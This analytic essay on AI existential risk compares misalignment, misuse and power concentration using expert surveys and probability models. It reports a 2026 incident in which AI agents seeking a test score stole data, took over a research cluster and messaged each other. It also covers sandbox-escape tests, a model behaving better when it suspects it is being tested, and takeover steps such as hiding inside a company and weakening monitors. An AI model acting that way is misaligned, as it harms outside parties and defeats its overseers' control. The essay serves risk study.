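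OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI started shutting the test down in response to a security alert on 19 July. Some of its staff had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour.

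How far this was from a terminal event is a matter of judgement. The agents were trying to get a passing score, could not keep running without OpenAI's computers, and made little effort to hide from people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier.

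Agents would have to take several more steps to reach a takeover, in Cotra's account. They would first set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months. They would then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company would hand over more and more of its work to these models, until governments and armies also depended on them. Cotra's 50% is her impression of how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability of takeover, and the later steps may be much harder than the early ones. One reader doubted that most ways of seizing physical power would be available to AI within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the first step in that time.

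Incidents of this kind led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It discussed the change in its August risk report and attributed it to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests. It has since reported better results from an experiment, described by Help Net Security, in which it gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

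Some of this apparent rapid improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 behaving better in tests than it would in real work. It was more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### The missing evidence on power concentration

None of the tests or incidents above directly concerns power concentration. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's misuse report, which mentions people using Claude to build surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents. Such surveillance can help a government stay in power, but it falls well short of lasting control over everyone else. Anthropic's August risk report argues that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low. That risk presumably includes someone training a model to be secretly loyal to one person,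 but the report is a company's assessment of its own products.

This pathway would probably produce fewer reports even if it were just as dangerous. An AI company can detect a criminal customer and publish what it finds. It is much less likely to see what a government does with its own AI, and it has less reason to publicise its own executives' attempts to gain power. A secretly loyal AI would also behave normally until the day of the coup. The shortage of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think the danger is small.

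### Four years without a terminal event

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI has caused no terminal event in the four years since. If the hazard had been constant at h per year, the chance of four years without one would have been e^(−4h). This is 5% when h is about 0.75, so the usual 95% upper bound on the hazard is 0.75 a year. This bound is extremely loose, since a hazard of 0.75 means a 53% chance of a terminal event each year.

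The record also does little to separate more plausible values. With the hazard of 0.30 used earlier for misalignment, four years without a terminal event would happen 30% of the time, and with the 0.02 used for misuse, 92% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about three, which a strong argument for the higher one could reasonably outweigh. No pathway has produced a terminal event, so the upper bound is the same for all of them.

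It is also unrealistic to assume a constant hazard. The AI of 2023 could hardly have ended humanity, so surviving the early years is very little evidence about the hazard. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of years counted as evidence.

| Quiet years that count | 95% upper bound on the yearly hazard | Chance of a terminal event each year at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
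| 2 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 150 | 0.02 | 2% |

If only the last year counts, the record is compatible with almost any annual risk of catastrophe. Lowering the upper bound on that risk to 2% would take about 150 years without a catastrophe, with AI equally dangerous throughout.

Extinction raises a further problem because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinctions, however high the risk was. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence about past extinction risk. Others treat it as ordinary evidence, as the forecaster in the earlier example did by becoming more optimistic after a year without a catastrophe. If the first group is right, even the bound of 0.75 is too strong for extinction. The bound would still apply to permanent tyranny or an unrecoverable collapse, because survivors could record them.

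### From precursors to hazards

Estimating the terminal hazard of misuse from smaller, more common incidents would require knowing at least how often people try to end humanity and how often such an attempt succeeds. The laboratory trial provides some evidence about how AI changes the success rate, but not about what the rate is without AI. Suppose that one person tries each year, and that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. If the chance of success was one in 100,000 without AI, the annual hazard rises from 0.00001 to 0.000014. If it was one in a thousand, the hazard rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. The trial fits both cases equally well, although the hazards differ by a factor of a hundred.

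Capability tests have the same limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests cannot show whether anyone would ever use a model to develop a biological weapon. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND told Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that we don't know which actor will try to exploit AI's biological abilities first. The known cases of misuse are evidence about thieves, spies and scientists with their own motives. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would be very unusual, so four years of records could easily include no such person, even if such people are the main source of terminal risk from misuse.

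Counting incidents doesn't solve this. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, and the number of incidents found depends on how hard companies look. The chance that an incident grows into a terminal catastrophe is what matters, and none has so far.

Intent matters less for misalignment than for misuse, since MIRI argues that an AI could kill everyone without wanting them dead. The Hugging Face agents showed a small example of this indifference when they harmed an outside company for the sake of a test score, so the incident is probably better evidence about terminal misalignment than a data theft is about terminal misuse. It is still one incident under reduced safeguards, and the agents lost their access once OpenAI noticed and began shutting them down. An AI that could take over would have to be able to prevent being shut down.

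## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe by cause

We can learn little about terminal risk from incidents, so people who want probabilities mostly ask experts. Several experts have given numbers for particular causes, but the numbers are hard to compare because they are estimates of different quantities. A 10% figure for misuse could be a crude risk, a net risk or a share.

### Ord's table

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his estimate of the chance that each of several causes would bring about an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Aird (2020) included many of these estimates in a public database. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

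| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Crude risks should add up to the total, but Ord's estimates add up to about 19%, while his total of one in six is 16.7%. If the estimates are independent net risks, they combine to 17.8%, which is closer but still too high. Ord rounded too heavily for us to tell from the gap which kind he meant. With a total this low, the two kinds are nearly the same.

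What Ord counted as "unaligned AI" matters more. Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the book never quite defines the term. Ord writes mostly about an AI that seizes control of the future, but also mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as a separate threat. Aird could not tell whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate includes misuse, or excludes it because Ord thinks it negligible or for some other reason.

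Some AI misuse could also be counted under other causes in the table. A virus designed with an AI's help would presumably count as an engineered pandemic. A permanent dictatorship that ruled through AI might count as one of the "dystopian scenarios" that Ord puts under other risks from human activity. Readers often cite the table as evidence that AI is the largest existential risk. It does support that claim, but they can't tell from it how Ord would divide AI risk between misalignment and misuse.

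### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put the question of cause directly to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
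- **Influence-seeking AIs:** developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without advances in AI.
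- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.

There was also an option for other scenarios. Because the researchers had to assume a catastrophe, their answers are shares.

The mean answer for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%, and the mean for other scenarios was 25%. The first three scenarios are forms of misalignment, and the median researcher gave them 50% in total. The means for war and misuse add up to about a third. Researchers gave the superintelligence scenario, which is the closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, no more probability than misuse. If these researchers were right, misalignment was the largest single danger, but it left substantial probability for the others.

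Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random. The medians are also misleading as shares of a whole, because they are between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the rest, which adds up to at most 82.5%.

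Power concentration was not on the list. Someone who feared a coup by the head of an AI company would have had to classify it under misuse or other scenarios. The researchers described some of these other scenarios in comments, but most had never appeared in a public write-up.

The question also left the order of events somewhat open to interpretation. Clarke and colleagues defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if one had existed by then. One of the researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. Clarke and colleagues also accepted that the scenarios might not be mutually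 exclusive. If a war destroys the cooperation needed to build AI carefully, and a misaligned AI then takes over, a respondent could reasonably attribute the catastrophe to either the war or the AI.

Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. They suggested that this might reflect competing risks, with these respondents finding the scenario as plausible as ever but now expecting something else to happen first.

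A scenario's crude risk is its share multiplied by the total risk. One of the survey's organisers later reported that the same respondents had put the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. If misuse has a share of about 16%, a total of 23% gives it a crude risk of roughly 3.7%, compared with 11.5% for the three misalignment scenarios. These figures are rough because multiplying the averages ignores any correlation between respondents' totals and the shares they gave. If the people who were most worried about AI overall gave misuse a small share, 3.7% is too high.

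### A survey about misalignment alone

That total appears in a discussion of another survey, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies (Bensinger, 2021, *Existential risk from AI survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

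The 30% is a crude risk of misalignment, but the 20% is the chance that too little safety research makes the future drastically worse. In the survey notes, Bensinger asks respondents to compare the actual future with the future of a similar world that made an enormous effort on AI safety. If misuse would have ruined that other world too, the lack of research made no drastic difference, so the case shouldn't count. In the ten-year example with three constant hazards, misalignment has a crude risk of 83%, but removing it lowers the total risk by only 58 percentage points. The research question also got the lower answer in Bensinger's survey, though respondents gave other reasons for this in their comments. Several pointed out that companies might fail to use the research.

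The risk of misuse cannot be found by subtracting Bensinger's figure for misalignment from the total in the earlier survey. The median for misalignment alone was 30%, three times the 10% median for AI catastrophe of any kind, and one consistent set of beliefs could not include both estimates.

The two surveys had different mixes of respondents. Of those who named their employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. MIRI staff gave misalignment a mean estimate of 80%, but respondents from other named organisations still had a median of 26%, so MIRI accounts for only part of the gap. The answer forms may also have contributed. Bensinger let people write in any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thinks made low answers look normal.

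Such gaps between groups are not unusual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey of 550 people between 2012 and 2014 found that those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for technical researchers.

A respondent's answer could depend heavily on how they read the question. One gave misalignment a 50% chance, but explained that this included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, since AI doesn't do what people want in those futures either. On a narrower reading, their answer was about 15%.

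### Carlsmith and Christiano

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built an estimate for misalignment out of six premises. In the version from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it would gain from power over people (65%).
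2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such an AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build one that will but still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these AIs seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

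Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. When he tried low and high values for them, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

This is a crude risk as long as the 65% in the first premise allows for the chance that another catastrophe stops people from building such AI before 2070. It can't be turned into a share, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". Misalignment would be half the combined risk if those also had a 5% chance, and over 90% if they had a 0.5% chance.

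The third premise is roughly the claim that alignment is hard. Someone who is certain of it but accepts Carlsmith's other original numbers gets a total probability of 13%. To reach the near-certain catastrophe that the preemption claim assumes, they would also have to be far more confident than he was that the AI gets built, people use it despite its misalignment, and nobody stops it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is one of the few people to have published estimates for both AI takeover and other ways of ruining the future. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts the estimates he gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, including 15 percentage points for takeover by AI systems that humans build themselves. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. That figure includes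 takeover, which leaves 24 points for other causes.

Christiano therefore thought humanity was slightly more likely to ruin its future in some other way than through an AI takeover. His "other" category is much wider than misuse and power concentration, since it covers any irreversible mistake. It is also unclear whether the category includes a terminal pandemic before powerful AI, because the ten years start when people build that AI. He has never claimed much precision for such numbers. When he estimated in 2019 that alignment failures reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, he added, "I made up 10%, it’s kind of a random number."

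### Multiplying the chances that safeguards fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways, which work like successive layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
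- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, assuming the layers before it have failed. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters, an "alignment fan", gives the layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

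The risk estimate is sensitive to its inputs. A forecaster who gives every layer a 50% chance of working gets a risk of 6.25%, while a 10% chance per layer gives 66% and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist who wants a risk below 5% has to be quite confident in particular layers. For example, if there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity.

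The method shares a weakness that Carlsmith acknowledges in his own. People are often reluctant to say that a step is nearly certain to fail, so adding steps tends to lower the product. If the forecaster with four even chances thought of a fifth layer and gave it an even chance of failing too, the risk would halve to about 3%. People may also find it difficult to imagine that the earlier layers have failed. If they did imagine it, they might lose much of their confidence in oversight.

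Cappelen and colleagues do not divide the risk by cause. They explicitly set aside whether destruction would come through weapons, a virus or economic disempowerment, and a technical plateau has to rule out destruction by terrorists using AI as well as by rogue AI. Their third layer also combines misuse and misalignment, because an AI that helps a terrorist kill everyone is aligned with its user, but its goals don't keep it from destroying humanity. Read literally, the 21.6% therefore includes misuse of extremely powerful AI as well as misalignment.

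Cappelen and colleagues explain how to add destruction by something other than AI. Suppose there is an independent 5% chance of it, and that it comes first. The alignment fan's chance of survival falls from 78.4% to 74.5%, so the total risk rises to 25.5%. They subtract the 5% from this new total, which leaves 20.5% for AI, rather than from the original 21.6%, because other causes also reduce the chance of each survival story. A forecaster could treat misuse of weaker AI as an "other cause" in the same way. They note that such cases could go in either category, for example when AI only slightly strengthens an already powerful terrorist group.

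### Surveys since 2023

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts to divide the risk of existential catastrophe among misalignment, misuse and power concentration. The Forecasting Research Institute treated AI as a single cause in its 2022 tournament, and its 2026 AGI forecasts are about when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts, which surveys machine learning researchers, reports that the median researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, but it does not break that figure down by cause.

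Other recent work surveys people's worries, which are easier to state than probability estimates but less useful here. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not the main worry in the replies. The team didn't treat the replies as predictions. A researcher can worry most about a harm that is nearly certain and still believe that a much less likely one would end humanity.

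The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes experts on how hard the most severe harms are to reduce. One warned that "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains" even with safety measures in place, and another called the centralisation of power perhaps the hardest risk to reduce. Both comments are about whether the dangers will persist, so someone could agree with them and still expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe first.

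### One set of numbers, several shares

Christiano's figures can show how much estimates depend on the wording of a question. As he gave them, they are crude risks, with a 22% chance of takeover and a 24% chance of other failures. Other failures therefore make up 24 of the 46 percentage points of total risk, or 52%.

Now suppose the same two figures came from a survey that asked how dangerous each pathway would be without the other. They would then be net risks, and the shares would depend on timing. If takeover comes first, it ends 220 out of 1,000 histories, and other failures end 24% of the remaining 780, which is 187. If other failures come first, they end 240 histories, and takeover ends 22% of the remaining 760, which is 167. If both dangers are present over the same period and the ratio of their hazards stays constant, each one's share is proportional to its accumulated hazard, −ln(1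 − net risk), which is 0.248 for takeover and 0.274 for other failures.

The last column shows the effect of a more pessimistic view of alignment by replacing Christiano's 22% with 80%, the mean answer from MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey.

| How to read the numbers | Other failures' share, takeover 22% | Other failures' share, takeover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Crude risks | 52% | Impossible |
| Net risks, takeover first | 46% | 6% |
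| Net risks, simultaneous | 52% | 15% |
| Net risks, other failures first | 59% | 28% |

With Christiano's own figures, the wording hardly matters, because other failures account for about half the risk on any reading. Similarly, a commenter on the survey by Clarke and colleagues used its shares to compare the importance of different research fields, and reported that the results stayed about the same in a model where some scenarios happen before others.

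The pessimistic figure of 80% and the 24% for everything else can't both be crude risks, because they add up to more than 100%. A pessimist who gives the 24% figure must therefore mean a net risk or a share. If it is a net risk, the share could be as low as 6% or as high as 28%, depending on which danger comes first. Pessimists are the people most likely to make the preemption claim, so their numbers need the most careful wording.

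### Do pessimists about alignment discount misuse?

If experts accept the preemption claim, those who think alignment is hard should give misuse a smaller share of the risk. The survey by Clarke and colleagues would be the natural place to check this, but they published only a shortened version of the results. When Bensinger asked in the comments whether respondents who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Clarke reported only weak correlations between some of the scenarios.

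Even a clear negative correlation between superintelligence and misuse would prove little. Each person had to divide 100% among six options, so giving more to one left less for the rest. If answers vary equally for all six, the average correlation between two options has to be −0.2, whatever people believe about alignment. The superintelligence share is also a poor measure of how hard someone thinks alignment is, because a person could think it is very hard and expect it to fail through many AIs instead of one.

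Bensinger published the individual answers to his survey, but he didn't ask about misuse, so the answers can only set an upper limit on the share of risk from pathways other than misalignment. A person who gives misalignment a crude risk of 80%, the average at MIRI, has at most 20 percentage points left for all other pathways combined, so their share can't exceed 20%. At the other named organisations the average was 28%, which allows a share of up to 72%.

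A few sources in Aird's database estimated the risks of both misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, which allows a very crude comparison. Ord's figures give engineered pandemics 25% of the risk from the two combined. Attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave median extinction risks of 5% for superintelligent AI and 2% for the largest engineered pandemic, a pandemic share of 29%. James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, put the risk at 0.05% for unaligned AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics, a pandemic share of 0.4%. Fodor's estimate for misaligned AI was the lowest, and his pandemic share was also by far the smallest, which is the opposite of what the preemption claim would suggest.

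Three sources are far too few to establish a pattern, and many engineered pandemics would have nothing to do with AI. Fodor's figures are also hard to compare with each other, because he estimated existential risk for AI but only extinction for pandemics. He may simply be sceptical of all such dangers. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely a catastrophe is from misaligned AI, from misuse, and from misuse if AI reliably obeyed its users.

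## How the pathways affect one another

Many of the calculations so far have treated the pathways as independent, meaning that how a world fares against one danger does not help predict how it fares against another. But the risks could be positively or negatively correlated. Reckless companies might both lose control of their own AI and let criminals use it. On the other hand, a criminal has little use for an AI that nobody can control, so success at alignment might make misuse easier. By Tsiatis's theorem, even perfect records of which catastrophe struck first could not show whether the pathways are independent, so the evidence has to come from how each kind of catastrophe would happen.

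### Two examples with the same averages

Suppose that half of all worlds are careless and half are careful. In a careless world, misalignment is fatal 80% of the time, and misuse would be fatal 60% of the time if nothing else had ended the world first. In a careful world, the figures are 20% and 10%. The two dangers are independent within each kind of world. Across all worlds, misalignment is fatal 50% of the time, and misuse would be fatal 35% of the time if nothing else had ended the world first.

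If misalignment comes first, 100 of every 500 careless worlds and 400 of every 500 careful ones survive it. Misuse then ends 60 of the remaining careless worlds and 40 of the remaining careful ones, which is 100 of the 500 survivors, or 20%. The average misuse risk across all the original worlds is 35%. The survivors' risk is lower because misalignment has already ended most of the careless worlds, which are more vulnerable to misuse.

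Now suppose that worlds differ in the quality of their alignment techniques, and that good techniques also make AI easier to misuse. With good techniques, misalignment is fatal 20% of the time and misuse 60%. With poor techniques, the figures are 80% and 10%. The averages are still 50% and 35%, but now 400 worlds with good techniques and 100 with poor ones survive misalignment. Misuse ends 240 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the survivors face a misuse risk of 50%.

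| Relation between the dangers | Misuse risk for survivors of misalignment | Total risk | Misuse's share if misalignment comes first | Misuse's share if misuse comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless worlds fail at both | 20% | 60% | 17% | 58% |
| Independent | 35% | 67.5% | 26% | 52% |
| Good alignment makes misuse easier | 50% | 75% | 33% | 47% |

The total risk from misalignment and misuse is lowest when the worlds that fail to prevent one also fail to prevent the other, since a world can end only once. Carelessness that leads to both failures lowers misuse's share of the total risk if misalignment comes first and raises it if misuse comes first.

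People who are sure that alignment will go badly should expect different levels of risk from misuse depending on why they are sure. In the examples, the risk from misalignment is 80% in both a careless world and a world with poor techniques. But if the opportunity for misuse comes first, misuse ends 60% of careless worlds and misaligned AI ends another 32%. In worlds with poor techniques, the figures are 10% and 72%. The preemption claim therefore fits better with pessimism about the technical problem than about the people working on it, though Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both.

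### Dangers with the same causes

Competition between AI companies is the most obvious shared cause. A company that fears being overtaken has less time to check whether its model has picked up the wrong goals and whether it will refuse to help a terrorist. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such conditions risk amplifiers and say they worsen every kind of AI risk. Their other amplifiers include accidents, companies' indifference to known dangers, and failures to coordinate.

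The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree in *Misalignment or misuse?* that slowing the race would probably reduce both dangers. They expect the same of other policies, such as independent risk assessments before a model's release, clearer liability for harm, and rules that make computing providers check who their customers are. People disagree about how well each would work, but the fact that a policy reduces one danger is no clear reason to expect it to worsen the other.

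Poor security is another shared cause. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. Weak security also helps a misaligned AI, as when the agents in the Hugging Face incident took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

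Sienicki and Sienicki give schematic formulas that show where such connections could arise. In their notation, the danger from an autonomous misaligned AI depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), access to outside systems (X), persistence (P), strategic competence (S), the degree of misalignment (Mₐ) and the weakness of safeguards (W). The danger from misuse depends on fewer things:

ρ(misalignment) = f(C, A, X, P, S, Mₐ, W)

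ρ(misuse) = g(C, X, Mᵤ, W)

Here Mᵤ is the severity of the harmful use. Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in both formulas, so a world that does badly on these tends to face more danger from both. The formulas have no numbers attached, so they can't show how strong the connection is. The misuse formula also omits Mₐ, and with it any effect of alignment on misuse, though Sienicki and Sienicki warn that leaving a factor out does not prove it irrelevant.

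Shared causes may matter less than the first example suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Laws and policing can stop a criminal, but by assumption they could do little against an AI that is already able and determined to overpower humanity. Suppose, then, that carelessness raises misuse risk from 10% to 60% as before, but raises misalignment risk only from 45% to 55%. The survivors' misuse risk is then 32.5%, almost the same as under independence. The argument applies less to a gradual loss of control, which would give institutions more chances to intervene.

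### When alignment makes misuse easier

The control argument can also be used to argue for the opposite effect. If nobody can rule the world with an AI that disobeys, making the AI obey removes that obstacle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, which might give its operators more power than anyone in history has had.

They argue that several alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse. One is representation engineering, in which developers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen them. The same method can make a model more dishonest or more inclined to seek power. For now it requires access to the model's internal workings, so the concern is mainly misuse by developers, people who steal a model, and anyone who downloads an open one.

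Other techniques train models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with ratings from an AI that follows written principles. Both aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a poisoner. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

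Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or redirect an AI, has the same problem. Many alignment researchers want it as insurance against getting an AI's goals wrong. But if developers can replace an AI's goals, so can a government that coerces the developers. A dictator would find it much harder to redirect an AI whose goals were fixed and included resisting misuse, but if those goals were badly chosen, its developers might be unable to correct them.

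Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think research on robustness is a good candidate for avoiding this problem. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when the model receives strange or hostile inputs, which could block manipulative prompts without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. They also see promise in control methods, which aim to keep an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Aligning an AI with the interests of every being that matters morally would also avoid the tradeoff in principle, because nobody would be left out, but whoever had access to such an AI might be able to retrain it to serve a smaller group.

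They call their conclusion speculative and examine only a few techniques. Their argument is also more convincing for future AI than for today's. Current models already follow instructions well enough for spies and thieves to use them, so better alignment may add little to what such people can do. It could add a great deal if a far more capable system would otherwise obey nobody.

Today's models offer some evidence that alignment techniques can serve people in power. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how governments and companies can use these techniques for censorship and manipulation. China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies can filter unwanted facts out of the training data, train a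 model to refuse certain questions, or add hidden instructions when it runs. The same methods stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. Censorship falls far short of lasting control over everyone, but a government that wanted such control would benefit from models that reliably refuse to discuss its crimes. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm.

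*If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a more extreme version of the argument. It predicts that the first AGIs will follow orders, that nobody will manage to stop others from building more, and that eventually one owner will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The danger grows with the number of owners. If each had a 1% chance per year of giving that order, the combined risk would be about 9% a year with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

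Several readers objected. One pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, presumably including a warning that a fight for control could be disastrous for everyone. Another doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third saw a contradiction in the essay, since an AGI that could defeat all its rivals by striking first could also stop anyone from building rivals. The essay's author replied that such an act could succeed and still be very difficult. These objections weaken the case for a quick catastrophe, but they all rely on the owners of extremely powerful AI choosing to use it well.

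Success at alignment would still reduce total risk even if the tradeoff were strong. In the second example, total risk is 82% with poor alignment techniques. Good techniques cut misalignment risk from 80% to 20%, but total risk falls only to 68% because misuse risk rises from 10% to 60%. If misuse risk had stayed at 10%, total risk would have fallen to 28%. The tradeoff therefore cancels most of the benefit, but good techniques would increase total risk only if they raised misuse risk above 77.5%.

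### Alignment research and the speed of AI progress

Alignment research could also increase danger by making powerful AI arrive sooner. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues this mainly through the example of RLHF. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for the public, governments and the press to accept, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects this pattern to repeat, with each advance in alignment making more powerful systems acceptable to customers, which brings in more money to build the next ones.

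Nielsen fears that AI systems will find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Companies can train their own models to withhold the recipe, but armies, criminals and people who object to restrictions will build or modify models that don't. He thinks making these unrestricted models is easier than keeping every model safe, because people broadly agree on what it means to understand the world but disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share.

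Nielsen says the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whoever ends up using it, so he is not simply worried about misuse instead of rogue AI. Faster progress could raise both dangers, unlike the tradeoff in the second example, where alignment lowers one and raises the other.

If alignment research brought every danger and every defence forward by two years, however, the same catastrophes would happen with the same probabilities, only earlier. The argument therefore requires defences to fall behind dangers. Nielsen gives a reason to expect this: companies pay for alignment because it improves their products, but they have much less reason to pay for public goods such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. He accepts that laws and institutions have improved as people have gained destructive power, but thinks it would be foolish to assume they will keep up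 with superintelligence.

He doesn't estimate how much alignment research has sped up the race. Another company might have found a different way to make chatbots presentable within a year or so, in which case RLHF had only a small effect. RLHF also made products much better, whereas research that finds hidden goals in a model might delay a release.

### Does terminal misuse require AI that is dangerous by itself?

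The pathways could also be linked through the level of capability each requires. One LessWrong commenter argued that misuse can cause extinction only once AI is very powerful, and that by then people also have to worry about what AI does without human direction. If so, there would be no period in which misuse could cause extinction before a misaligned takeover became possible. The commenter concluded only that both dangers need attention, but the argument also seems to support the preemption claim.

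Suppose that a catastrophe from misaligned AI and one from misuse become possible on the same day. Neither has then preempted the other, and the one with the higher hazard is more likely to happen first. An AI that could overpower humanity might also be aligned well enough not to try. To show that misaligned AI preempts misuse, one would still have to argue that misaligned AI would act very soon after it became able to, or that the hazard of misuse would be much lower.

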